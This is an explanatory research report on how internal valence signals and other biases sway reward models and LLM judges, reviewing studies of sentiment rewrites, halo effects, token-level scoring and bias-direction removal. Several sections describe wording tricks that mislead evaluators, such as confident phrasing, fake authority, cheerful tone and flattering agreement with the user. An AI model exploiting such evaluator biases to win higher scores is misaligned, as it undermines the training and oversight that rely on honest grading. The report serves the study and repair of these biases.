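# Internal valence representations and evaluative bias in reward models and LLM judges

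## What are reward models, LLM judges and internal valence representations?

Reward models and LLM judges are language models that score text, usually text written by other language models. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) Developers use the scores to train new models, rank systems and check AI output in quantities too large for people to read. This report calls both kinds of model evaluators. An evaluator's score should reflect merit, meaning the quality it is asked to judge, such as helpfulness, correctness or safety.

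Valence is a psychological term for how positive or negative something is. Grief, for example, has negative valence, and relief has positive valence. Researchers have found signals inside language models that track valence, and altering those signals changed what the models wrote and chose. If such a signal also affects an evaluator's scores, a cheerful answer could score higher than a better but gloomier one, and any model trained on those scores would learn to be cheerful. However, much of the evidence comes from models that were writing or choosing rather than grading, and the same signals may not affect grades.

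### How a reward model produces a number

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and ordinarily outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To build a reward model, developers replace the layer that produces these probabilities with one that outputs a single number. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design, in which the model reads a prompt and a response, and a small linear layer converts its internal state at the last token, a list of numbers, into the score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. Information about the response, such as its factual content or politeness, can therefore affect the score only if it is encoded in the internal state at the last token.

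The training data consist of pairs. People, or sometimes another language model, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, note that these preferences often mix several aims, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

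P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. As Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) write it in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, training minimises the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). This depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

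The loss also doesn't depend on why a response was preferred. If w is the weights of the final linear layer and h is the internal state it takes as input, each training pair moves w in the direction h_chosen − h_rejected, by an amount that shrinks as the model gets the pair right. If the chosen responses are more accurate and, on average, also warmer, the weights come to reward warmth as well as accuracy, because nothing in the loss separates the two.

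A few reward models have a more complicated output. ArmoRM, an open model with 8 billion parameters, predicts 19 separate ratings and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, so it has no single w.

### How an LLM judge produces a score

An LLM judge gives its evaluation as a reply to a prompt, so it needs no new output layer. The prompt contains instructions and the material to be graded. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts these prompts by the type of reply required: a score (often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10), a yes or no, a choice between two responses, or a selection from a longer list.

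*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of using LLMs as judges. In the study, GPT-4, then among the strongest models, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The researchers also tested for evaluative bias, which is a change in score caused by something other than merit. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, which does not affect the quality of either, GPT-4 gave consistent results in only 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 23.8%.

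Although a judge replies in words, its last step has much the same form as a reward model's. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of weights, u, and the product u·h is that token's raw score. When a judge replies immediately with "A" or "B", the probability of "A" relative to "B" is σ((u_A − u_B)·h), ignoring any constants, so u_A − u_B plays the same role as w in a reward model. A judge that writes out its reasoning first is harder to analyse, because valence could affect the reasons it generates well before it gives a grade.

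### Hidden states and directions

The internal state h is a hidden state, the list of numbers that a model holds for a token at a given layer. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely studied open reward model, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each list is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and many properties of text correspond roughly to directions in that space. A valence direction runs from the states typical of negative examples towards those typical of positive ones.

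The simplest way to find such a direction is a difference of means. Researchers run positive and negative examples through the model, average the hidden states of each group and subtract:

v = mean(h for positive examples) − mean(h for negative examples)

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used 224 short passages about positive states such as relief and serenity, and 224 about negative ones such as dread and frustration. The subtraction captures every consistent difference between the two groups, including unwanted ones. To reduce the unwanted differences, Berg and Kaiser took 96 neutral passages, found the ten directions in which these varied most, and removed those components from v.

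Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of hidden states varies most, without using labels. Researchers then check what that direction corresponds to. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) applied this method to hidden states from models that were stating whether they supported or opposed various opinions. The opinions were chosen so that the models supported and opposed roughly equal numbers of them. With an unbalanced set, the direction of greatest variation might have reflected topic instead.

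Finding a direction does not establish that the model uses it. Three kinds of experiment bear on that, and they answer different questions.

- Probing fits a simple predictor, usually a linear one, to hidden states. If it can read valence off them, the information is present. The model may still ignore it.
- Steering replaces h with h + a·v while the model runs, for some chosen amount a. If the output shifts, and shifts more than it does for random directions of the same size, the output is sensitive to v.
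- Removal replaces h with h − (h·v)v, for a v of length 1, which deletes the component along v. If behaviour then changes, the model was relying on that component at that layer.

Steering along a direction and removing it can give different results. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, found a direction for good and bad outcomes in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while it moved through a text maze. Pushing the hidden state along that direction by a natural amount changed 3.8% of the model's moves, against at most 1% for each of eight other directions. The model also behaved differently after an announcement of a good outcome than after a bad one, but removing the direction only reduced this gap from 0.313 to 0.303. The model's ordinary response to good and bad news therefore depended very little on the direction at that layer. The model was choosing moves, and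 an evaluator might behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to use both tests, since steering alone can succeed through features that merely accompany valence.

### Content valence, verdict and own-state valence

"Positive" can describe the text under judgment, the evaluator's opinion of that text, or the evaluator's own situation.

Content valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a text is, in tone or subject. A user's message that a dog has died after fourteen years has negative content valence. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 messages like this and measured its hidden states just before it replied. The directions they had found for emotions such as sadness were active on messages that matched those emotions, including some that never named the emotion.

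A verdict is the evaluator's answer, such as yes or no, support or oppose, or a high or low score. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, a model gave a positive verdict when it read "Abortion should be a legal option" and chose "support". The statement's tone does not determine which option the model chooses.

Own-state valence is a model's internal estimate of how well or badly things are going for it. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) measures it relative to the system's goals and does not claim that the system experiences anything. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in this sense, a model that is failing at its task is in a low state if its goal is to complete the task. A judge might be in a low state when its user keeps rejecting its grades, regardless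 of what it is grading.

Suppose an LLM judge is grading an accurate letter that tells a patient their cancer has returned. The content is grim, but the letter deserves a high mark, and nothing is going badly for the judge. A competent evaluator has to distinguish the tone of the content, the quality of the letter and its own state, but a judge might confuse them. People tend to praise things in warm language and condemn them in cold language, so tone is a fair guide to opinion in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues suggest that models trained on human writing learn statistical links of this sort between what is good, what is true and what people agree with. A reward model has the added difficulty of combining every consideration into one number.

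There is some evidence that reward models use overlapping directions to represent different qualities. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) computed directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity in the Skywork reward model and found cosine similarities between them of 0.534 to 0.917, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. A general good–bad signal would produce this overlap, but so would training data in which helpful answers are usually also correct and safe.

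Researchers can also confuse these meanings. One of the positive passages that Berg and Kaiser used is narrated by a programmer whose code compiles on the first try. The words are pleasant and things are going well for the narrator, so a direction built from such passages could track either. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and do not by themselves persistently track any one character's state, including the AI assistant's. Given that finding, a direction extracted from emotional stories is better described as content valence until there is evidence that it represents something more.

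### The hypothesis and the arithmetic of a score

The hypothesis is that an evaluator contains a valence direction that is the same across many subjects and kinds of judgment, that an answer's position along this direction causally affects its score, and that this effect remains when answers have equal merit. Each of these claims could be false even if others are true. The direction might exist but not affect scores, or it might affect them only to the extent that it tracks merit.

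For a reward model with a linear output, a little algebra isolates the part of the score that belongs to valence. The score is

r = w·h + b

where h is the final hidden state (after the model's last rescaling step), w the weights and b a constant. Let v be a valence direction of length 1. Any hidden state splits into a part along v and a remainder, h⊥, at right angles to it:

h = (h·v)v + h⊥, with h⊥·v = 0

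Putting this into the formula for the score gives

r = (w·v)(h·v) + w·h⊥ + b

The first term is valence's contribution to the score. It multiplies h·v, which measures how positive the answer is in the model's representation, by w·v, the weight the output layer gives to positivity. When the evaluator compares two answers, the constant cancels, and valence contributes (w·v)(h_A·v − h_B·v) to the difference between their scores. Valence therefore has no effect on the comparison when both answers have the same tone, however large w·v is, but even a small w·v can matter if their tones differ greatly.

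Suppose a user asks whether a business plan will work. One answer is correct and blunt, and the other is wrong and cheerful. Suppose also that the rest of the score, w·h⊥ + b, measures merit perfectly.

| Answer | Merit (w·h⊥ + b) | Valence (h·v) | Score if w·v = 0 | Score if w·v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, blunt | 2.0 | −1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, cheerful | 1.2 | +1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

With no weight on valence, the correct answer leads by 0.8, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a σ(0.8) = 0.69 probability of winning. With a weight of 0.5, it trails by 0.2, and the probability falls to σ(−0.2) = 0.45. The ranking flips when the weight passes 0.4, because 0.4 times the valence gap of 2 equals the merit gap of 0.8.

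The example assumes that all the merit lies in the remainder, which is rarely true in real cases. Pleasantness and merit can correlate. If rude answers in the training data also tended to be careless, then tone is evidence of quality, and a reward model that gives tone some weight may predict human preferences better than one that gives it none. A nonzero first term is therefore a bias only when it changes the score while merit is held fixed, for example when rewriting a correct answer in a brighter tone, without changing any facts, raises its score. This test is fairly clear for correctness but less clear for helpfulness, since kindness to an anxious user may be part of what makes an answer helpful.

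In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) used this kind of decomposition on other features. They looked for directions in eight reward models that corresponded to tricks such as fake authority and missing caveats, and subtracted those components from w. Subtracting the whole component along a single direction v sets w·v to zero, as in the table's first column of scores. The chosen edits subtracted 1.1 to 2.5 times the full component, so the altered models gave responses lower scores for using the tricks. On the targeted kinds of trick, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the good answer rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points.

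Their way of selecting pairs would also bias a study of valence. They computed each direction only from pairs in which the model had wrongly preferred the flawed answer, and the average cosine between w and the direction rose from −0.05 to +0.24. The cosine had to be positive because the flawed answer has the higher score in every such pair, so the difference between the hidden states must point partly along w. This selection is suitable for a repair, but a researcher who picked "positive" examples from answers a model had overrated would find valence in its scores whether or not it was there.

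We also can't tell from a term's size in the final sum what would happen if valence changed earlier in the network, because a change in an early layer alters everything computed after it, including h⊥, and the formula for r doesn't include those effects. Nadaf ranked the components of two reward models by how much each added to the score, then by how much the score changed when the component's activity for a preferred answer was replaced with its activity for a rejected one. The two rankings did not agree, with an average rank correlation of −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On one helpfulness pair, the last layers contributed most to Skywork's sum, but swapping the first layers changed the score most. The exact figures are rough because Nadaf tested only one pair per quality.

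## Do judges and reward models score positive wording higher?

Tone affects scores, but positive wording doesn't reliably raise them. LLM judges have penalised all kinds of emotional language, but negative emotion far more than cheerfulness. Reward models give high scores to positive words when a question asks for something good, and to negative words when it asks for something bad. Nearly all of this evidence comes from evaluators that were grading, so it bears directly on the hypothesis. But it consists only of texts and scores, and several internal mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

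### Cheerful, sad, angry and fearful answers

To measure what they call sentiment bias, researchers rewrite an answer in an emotional voice, try to keep its facts the same, and check whether the judge's verdict changes. An early version of this test, which later studies have reused, is part of CALM, a set of automated tests for twelve biases in LLM judges. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran it on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

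GPT-4-Turbo wrote a good answer and a weaker one to each of 500 questions from mathematics and science tests, and a judge picked the better one. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote one answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and the judge picked again. The robustness rate is the share of questions on which both picks were the same. Without rewriting, the judges repeated their picks on 97.0% to 99.9% of questions, so random variation explains very little of the change in picks after rewriting. The table gives the average robustness rate over the six judges, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

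| Emotion added | To the better answer | To the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.72 (0.61–0.80) | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) |
| Sad | 0.36 (0.26–0.66) | 0.94 (0.91–0.98) |
| Angry | 0.36 (0.24–0.64) | 0.95 (0.92–0.99) |
| Fearful | 0.34 (0.24–0.64) | 0.95 (0.92–0.99) |

Ye and colleagues concluded that LLM judges tend to prefer text without emotion. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful tone changed about 28% of the judges' picks. A simple preference for positive language would have changed few picks, because the better answer was usually winning already. Accuracy also typically fell, so the changes mostly went against the cheerful answer.

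Negative emotion had a much larger effect. Five of the six judges kept only 24% to 38% of their picks when the better answer was rewritten to sound sad, angry or fearful. A judge choosing at random would have kept half, so these judges were systematically switching away from the rewritten answers. The exception was ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), a weaker model, which kept about 65% of its picks.

Sad wording lowered an answer's score about as much as angry or fearful wording, even though sadness is usually less intense (lower in arousal, in psychological terms). Cheerful wording lowered the score far less than any of the three. The penalty therefore followed valence more closely than intensity. A judge with an internal valence signal would behave like this if it also marked down emotional language in general. A judge with ordinary standards of style would too, because fear is stranger than cheerfulness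 in a maths tutor.

The right-hand column is more relevant to the practical concern that judges might prefer a bad answer because it sounds pleasant. Cheerful rewrites of the worse answer changed about 8% of picks, and negative rewrites changed 5% or 6%. The difference is small, but it is in the direction a positivity bias would predict. However, the robustness rate doesn't record which way a pick changed, so some judges may have switched from the worse answer to the better one.

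The rewrites also changed more than tone. In one example, a frustrated version of a wrong claim about decimals adds that "it ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality", which is padding as well as negative wording. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared two answers about whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page running from "lever" to "litter". It first preferred a formal answer to a chatty one. After an angry rewrite, the formal answer ended with "Get it right!", and Claude criticised it as confrontational and condescending. The criticism was reasonable, since insulting the reader makes an answer less helpful. But both versions of the formal answer also wrongly said that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet, and Claude called the answer accurate both times.

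The judges CALM tested are now more than two years old, and its sentiment test covers only choices between two answers. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) applies the same idea to judges that score a single answer. It counts a systematic change in score as bias if the rewrite kept the answer's facts and logic.

### Automated searches for bias

Ye and colleagues chose their twelve biases in advance, whereas Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, built a system that looks for new ones. It starts with seven known biases, including sentiment. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to one of these biases. The judge under test compares the answers and explains its choice. The teacher then uses the explanations for wrong choices to propose further biases that might account for the errors. The system tests each proposed bias by applying it to the worse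 answers in JudgeBench, a test set with objectively correct verdicts, and keeps the bias if the judge's error rate goes up.

Across seven small open judges, the system validated between 14 and 48 biases each, including preferences for novel information and for answers that match a source word for word. The rewrites raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points, and by 11.1 points in mathematics, where the judges had originally made the fewest errors. Larger judges had fewer biases. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the system found 48 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 27 in the 7-billion model and 19 in the 14-billion model. But four of five strong models did no better than guessing on a harder version of JudgeBench that Lai and colleagues built from these rewrites.

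The search began with sentiment already in the library, so it did not discover that bias independently, and the average error rates combine many biases. It does show that many other features of wording can sway a judge, and some of them could easily occur alongside positive language. For instance, a rewrite that makes an answer sound novel may well include words like "exciting" or "groundbreaking", and a judge that preferred it might be responding to the novelty, the enthusiasm or both. The counts of biases are probably too high, because any rise in the error rate was enough to validate a bias, and small rises can occur by chance.

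### Do scores on separate criteria move together?

The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression on ratings of particular qualities, as when a teacher who enjoys an essay also marks its spelling generously. A general good–bad signal inside a judge should have the same effect. Suppose that a judge's score on criterion k is

s_k = m_k + λ_k·g + noise

where m_k is the answer's merit on that criterion, g is a signal shared by all the criteria, and λ_k is the weight the judge gives to it. Scores on any two criteria with positive weights will then tend to rise and fall together, even if the underlying merits are unrelated. The trouble is that merits usually are related. A system that gives correct answers tends to give complete ones as well.

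An experiment can avoid this problem. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes one in which a model rates one attribute of an item, with and without a positive or negative description of a second, independent attribute. If the description changes the rating, that is a halo effect. Most of the evidence on LLM judges, however, is correlational.

Judges' scores on different criteria can be very highly correlated. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. They were instructed not to mix the criteria, but the rank correlation between most pairs was above 0.93. An earlier study, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), found that style scores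 correlated perfectly with overall scores, while conciseness correlated only weakly.

Another of Feuer and colleagues' results counts against the single signal that this seems to suggest. If one impression determined everything, the scores on the five criteria should predict the overall verdict well. But those scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it did not reason first. Whatever the criteria scores had in common was therefore not the main influence on DeepSeek's verdicts in that setting.

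Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried more carefully to separate halo from real quality. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese student essays on five skills, three times each. After Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model to account for each essay's quality, each skill's difficulty and each judge's severity, the residuals for different skills still correlated, at 0.264 on average and between 0.15 and 0.49 across judges. The raw correlations were between 0.48 and 0.79, so much of what looks like halo in uncorrected scores is probably there because good writers are good at several skills.

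Trained human raters show halo too. In a follow-up, Sunkavalli had the judges score two sets of English essays that pairs of human raters had scored on the same traits. On the first set, the judges' median leftover correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the human raters. On the second, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. An earlier comparison had found the opposite, but it used different essays for people and judges. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved. Still, there is no good evidence that LLM judges have an unusually strong halo.

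Asking for each skill's score in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper judges. A judge that writes five scores in one reply can keep the later scores consistent with the earlier ones. Separate calls prevent this, but the judge still reads the same essay, so any signal that the essay itself produces should remain. The format of the reply therefore better explains the part of the effect that disappeared. The remaining 0.16 could come from a general impression, or from aspects of quality that the statistical model missed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had judges score one criterion at a time in its main tests, partly to avoid halo effects.

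### Every one-word answer to one question

Some tests designed for judges don't work on reward models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) used nine of CALM's tests on newer evaluators and points out that five of them reorder the responses or refer to them by label, so they don't apply to a model that scores each response alone. But a reward model takes little compute to run and returns a number, so researchers can test it far more exhaustively.

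In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have 256,000. The tokens include ordinary words, fragments of words, computer code, emoji and blank space. Nine of the reward models were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public ranking, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters.

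Two reward models from the same developer gave these results:

| Reward model | Among the highest scores | Among the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | LOVE (4.6), felicity (4.5), sonder (4.2), HOPE (4.2), bliss (3.9) | murderers (−9.5), ransomware (−9.4), massacres (−9.3) |
| Llama-based, 3 billion parameters | freedom (3.4), LOVE (3.3), LIFE (3.2), CONNECTION (3.0), imagination (2.8) | .assertFalse (−11.4), .startswith (−11.0), .setText (−10.8) |

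Both models rank pleasant words at the top. The bottom of the Gemma-based model's list contains many violent words and insults, as we would expect if its scores reflected valence. The bottom of the Llama-based model's list is mostly computer code, which is useless as an answer but not especially unpleasant.

Christian and colleagues measured the link with sentiment using two word lists compiled by human experts. One labels words as positive or negative, and the other, AFINN-111, rates them from −5 to +5. Positive words scored higher on both lists. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may be more sensitive at the positive end because people giving preferences are usually asked to choose the better response, not the worse one. If so, a reward model might separate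 good answers from excellent ones but distinguish poorly between bad and terrible ones, which would be a problem for preventing harm.

### Positive words or correct answers?

A reward model that judged only how well an answer fits the question would also score "love" above "massacres" as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues therefore changed the question to one about the worst thing ever, and the negative words then received the higher scores. In five of the ten models, the slope was also steeper among negative words than among positive ones.

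A simple formula helps to show what this does and doesn't rule out. Let s be a word's sentiment, and let f be +1 when the question asks for something good and −1 when it asks for something bad. Suppose that

score = c + (a + f·b)·s

where a is the reward for positivity as such, b is the reward for fitting the question, and c is everything else. The slope of score against sentiment is a + b for the positive question and a − b for the negative one. The second slope was negative, so b must be larger than a. In other words, fitness to the question outweighed raw positivity. But a need not be zero. Slopes of +1.0 and −0.6, for example, would give b = 0.8 and a = 0.2, which is a smaller but still real bonus for cheerful words whatever the question.

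Some evidence suggests that they do. Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for high- and low-scoring responses of up to three tokens in the small Gemma-based model. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the best response they found contained "LIFE" and scored 9.4. When it asked for the worst thing ever, the best contained "regret" and scored 4.6. Scores are only comparable within the same prompt, so a fairer measure is the gap between the best and worst responses to each question, which was 22.0 points for the positive question and 17.1 for the negative one. A fitting negative answer beat gibberish by less than a fitting positive answer did. When the researchers allowed longer responses, statements that the matter is subjective scored well on both questions, especially the negative one. This could be because the model scores negative words lower, but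 it could also be because people agree less about the worst thing ever than about the greatest.

Common words also tended to score higher, and positive words are more common in English than negative ones, so part of the apparent preference for positivity might be a preference for common words. After Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, word frequency still had a significant positive effect in five of the ten models for the "greatest" question, two for a "best" version, and eight for the "worst" version.

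The study also compared the reward models' scores with human choices from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had chosen 1.8 million times between pairs of things, people and concepts. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between the models and people, and 0.55 between pairs of models. People ranked the universe first and gravity seventh, but both had an average rank of 320 among the models. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, and others chose "Compassion" and "Imagination", which fits an excess preference for emotionally warm ideas. However, people ranked the Holocaust last and most models ranked it substantially higher, though a strong aversion to negative content should have kept it at the bottom. The comparison is rough because the users were volunteers who saw pictures, and the website asked them which item they ranked higher, not which was greatest.

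### Words for groups of people

Reward models gave some of their lowest scores to words for groups of people. Out of roughly 7,500 items, "Black people" ranked about 203rd among human users of EloEverything, but its average rank among the reward models was 6,591. "Homosexuals" was close to the very bottom of the Llama-based model's list for the greatest thing ever, below several fragments of code.

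Christian and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training models to be harmless. If words for minority groups appear mostly in hateful text, and raters reject that text, a reward model can learn to give the words themselves low scores. Hate speech detectors have made the same error, flagging innocent uses of words such as "Muslim". Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation directly on the training data.

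In the searches with the small Gemma-based model, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring responses both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst. If the model represented the word as strongly negative and otherwise scored it on how well it fitted the question, it should have scored well as an answer to the second. The low scores therefore look more like a penalty for mentioning the group at all than negative valence attached to it. Such a penalty would still be harmful in practice, since a model trained on these scores could learn to avoid naming these groups even where it is appropriate, as in a history lesson.

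### Preferences inherited from pretraining

Reward models also differ in which good things they favour, and some of these differences predate their preference training. Developers build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a huge body of text, in a stage called pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this earlier learning remains in the reward model. They tested the same ten reward models with 54 prompts, half asking for the best of things and half for the worst, and compared scores for two sets of words that psychologists use. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual achievement, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

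On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The differences were moderate (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five about communion and none about agency, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, as expected if the models' answers reflected different values.

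Reward models on a public leaderboard differ in many ways besides their starting point, so the researchers trained their own from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using identical preference data and training settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed much the same even though both models continued to learn. With a second dataset, the gap largely disappeared, but only after about 100,000 preference pairs or more. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with either of the others. Two reward models from another developer still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method deliberately preserved the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved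 its values as well.

The researchers then looked for the same preferences in the original language models. These were predicting words and not grading, so the evidence is about where the preference comes from. Llama gave relatively high probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words, both before and after the developers had trained them to follow instructions. To compare the models over the whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues calculated

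½(p + q)·(log q − log p)

for each token, where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would ever use from dominating the result. For the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest value of all. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" came out ahead of "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that they tested, and the gap mostly grew with the size of the models.

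Agency and communion are both positive, so these results don't show a bias towards positivity. They do make it more plausible that a reward model could inherit a general valence signal, because preference training evidently adjusts existing values rather than creating them from nothing.

A less prominent result of the study, on words for moral concerns, is closer to raw preference. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, whether the prompt asked for the best or the worst thing. Because these differences did not depend on the question, they behave like the term a in the formula above rather than b. But they are only differences between model families, so they don't establish that any family overvalues these words in absolute terms.

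### Biases that persist in newer reward models

The single-word studies do not show what happens with full answers whose correctness is known. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on such answers, including the model then ranked first on RewardBench 2. They looked at length, expressions of uncertainty, an option's position in a list, agreement with the user (as opposed to flattery) and resemblance to the style of particular language models. They did not test emotional tone, but several of their results affect how such a test should be designed.

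The uncertainty test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer without changing the answer itself. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer carried this hedge. Every model also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same wrong answer with it, which is the reverse of what a user would want. Confidence and positivity often occur together in writing, and rewriting an answer to sound more positive may also remove hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think". A researcher who didn't control for this could conclude that a model prefers positive tone when it actually prefers confidence.

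Length biased different reward models in opposite directions. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, favoured long answers. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove that preference, overcorrected and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Some evaluators might similarly reward positive wording while others penalise it, in which case an average over many evaluators could hide strong effects in both directions.

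Fein and colleagues also tried to remove each bias. They computed a difference-of-means direction from contrasting pairs, such as hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, and removed that component from the final hidden state. This reduced the biases for length and uncertainty, and for position in three of the models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the changes and never fell below 69.3%. In the DeBERTa-based model, the correlation between score and length on that benchmark dropped from 0.61 to 0.07. With the uncertainty direction removed, the models still scored direct answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they had ranked incorrectly.

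The bias toward agreeing with the user was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward models could otherwise get right, the models favored the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Deleting a direction for agreement reduced this only by also reducing agreement with users who were right, or by causing other problems. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement overlaps with information the models need. Positive tone could be hard to remove for the same reason, since it is also sometimes evidence of a good answer.

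The last bias was sensitivity to the styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, but every reward model had some with magnitudes between 0.2 and 0.4 for individual language models. If a reward model gives higher scores to the style of a language model that tends to write upbeat answers, it could score upbeat answers higher without representing their valence.

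## Do language models contain a general good–bad direction?

Language models contain directions that separate good from bad across many subjects, but probably several of these rather than a single general one. The best-established direction tracks how pleasant a text is. Others track whether the model's own work is going well, or which of two tasks it will choose, and steering along them has different effects. Almost all of this evidence comes from models that were reading, writing, solving problems or making choices. The task closest to grading was judging whether their own mathematics would turn out right.

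### Early sentiment directions

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. When they fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network generated positive or negative reviews. The training data didn't label reviews as positive or negative, but a reviewer's opinion helps predict the next character.

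In 2023, Tigges and colleagues found that transformer language models represent sentiment along a direction in their middle layers. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026) tested sentiment directions on texts from different genres, historical periods and languages. A direction fitted to one collection of texts worked nearly as well on others, although sentiment followed a straight line only approximately.

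Content valence and opinion usually agree in reviews, so they are hard to separate there. The 2026 studies used other material, which makes it easier to tell what each direction measures.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues started from 171 words for emotions. For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the hidden states in each story from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and computed

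v_e = mean(h for stories about emotion e) − mean(h for stories about all emotions)

Subtracting the overall mean removes whatever all the stories have in common. Like Berg and Kaiser, the researchers then removed the main directions of variation in neutral text. They removed enough directions to explain half of that variation.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Two versions of the message differ only in the dose, which is 1,000 milligrams in one and a life-threatening 8,000 in the other. In late layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose.

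If Claude has a general good–bad direction, it should be one of the main ways the 171 vectors differ. Principal component analysis supported this. The first component explained 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It correlated 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness for the 45 emotions covered by an earlier psychological study. The second component explained 15% of the variance and correlated 0.66 with arousal.

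Valence is therefore the largest single difference between emotions in Claude, but it accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the pattern surprising and expect even a simple model of word meanings to show something similar. A pattern like this is weak evidence that Claude uses valence to make decisions.

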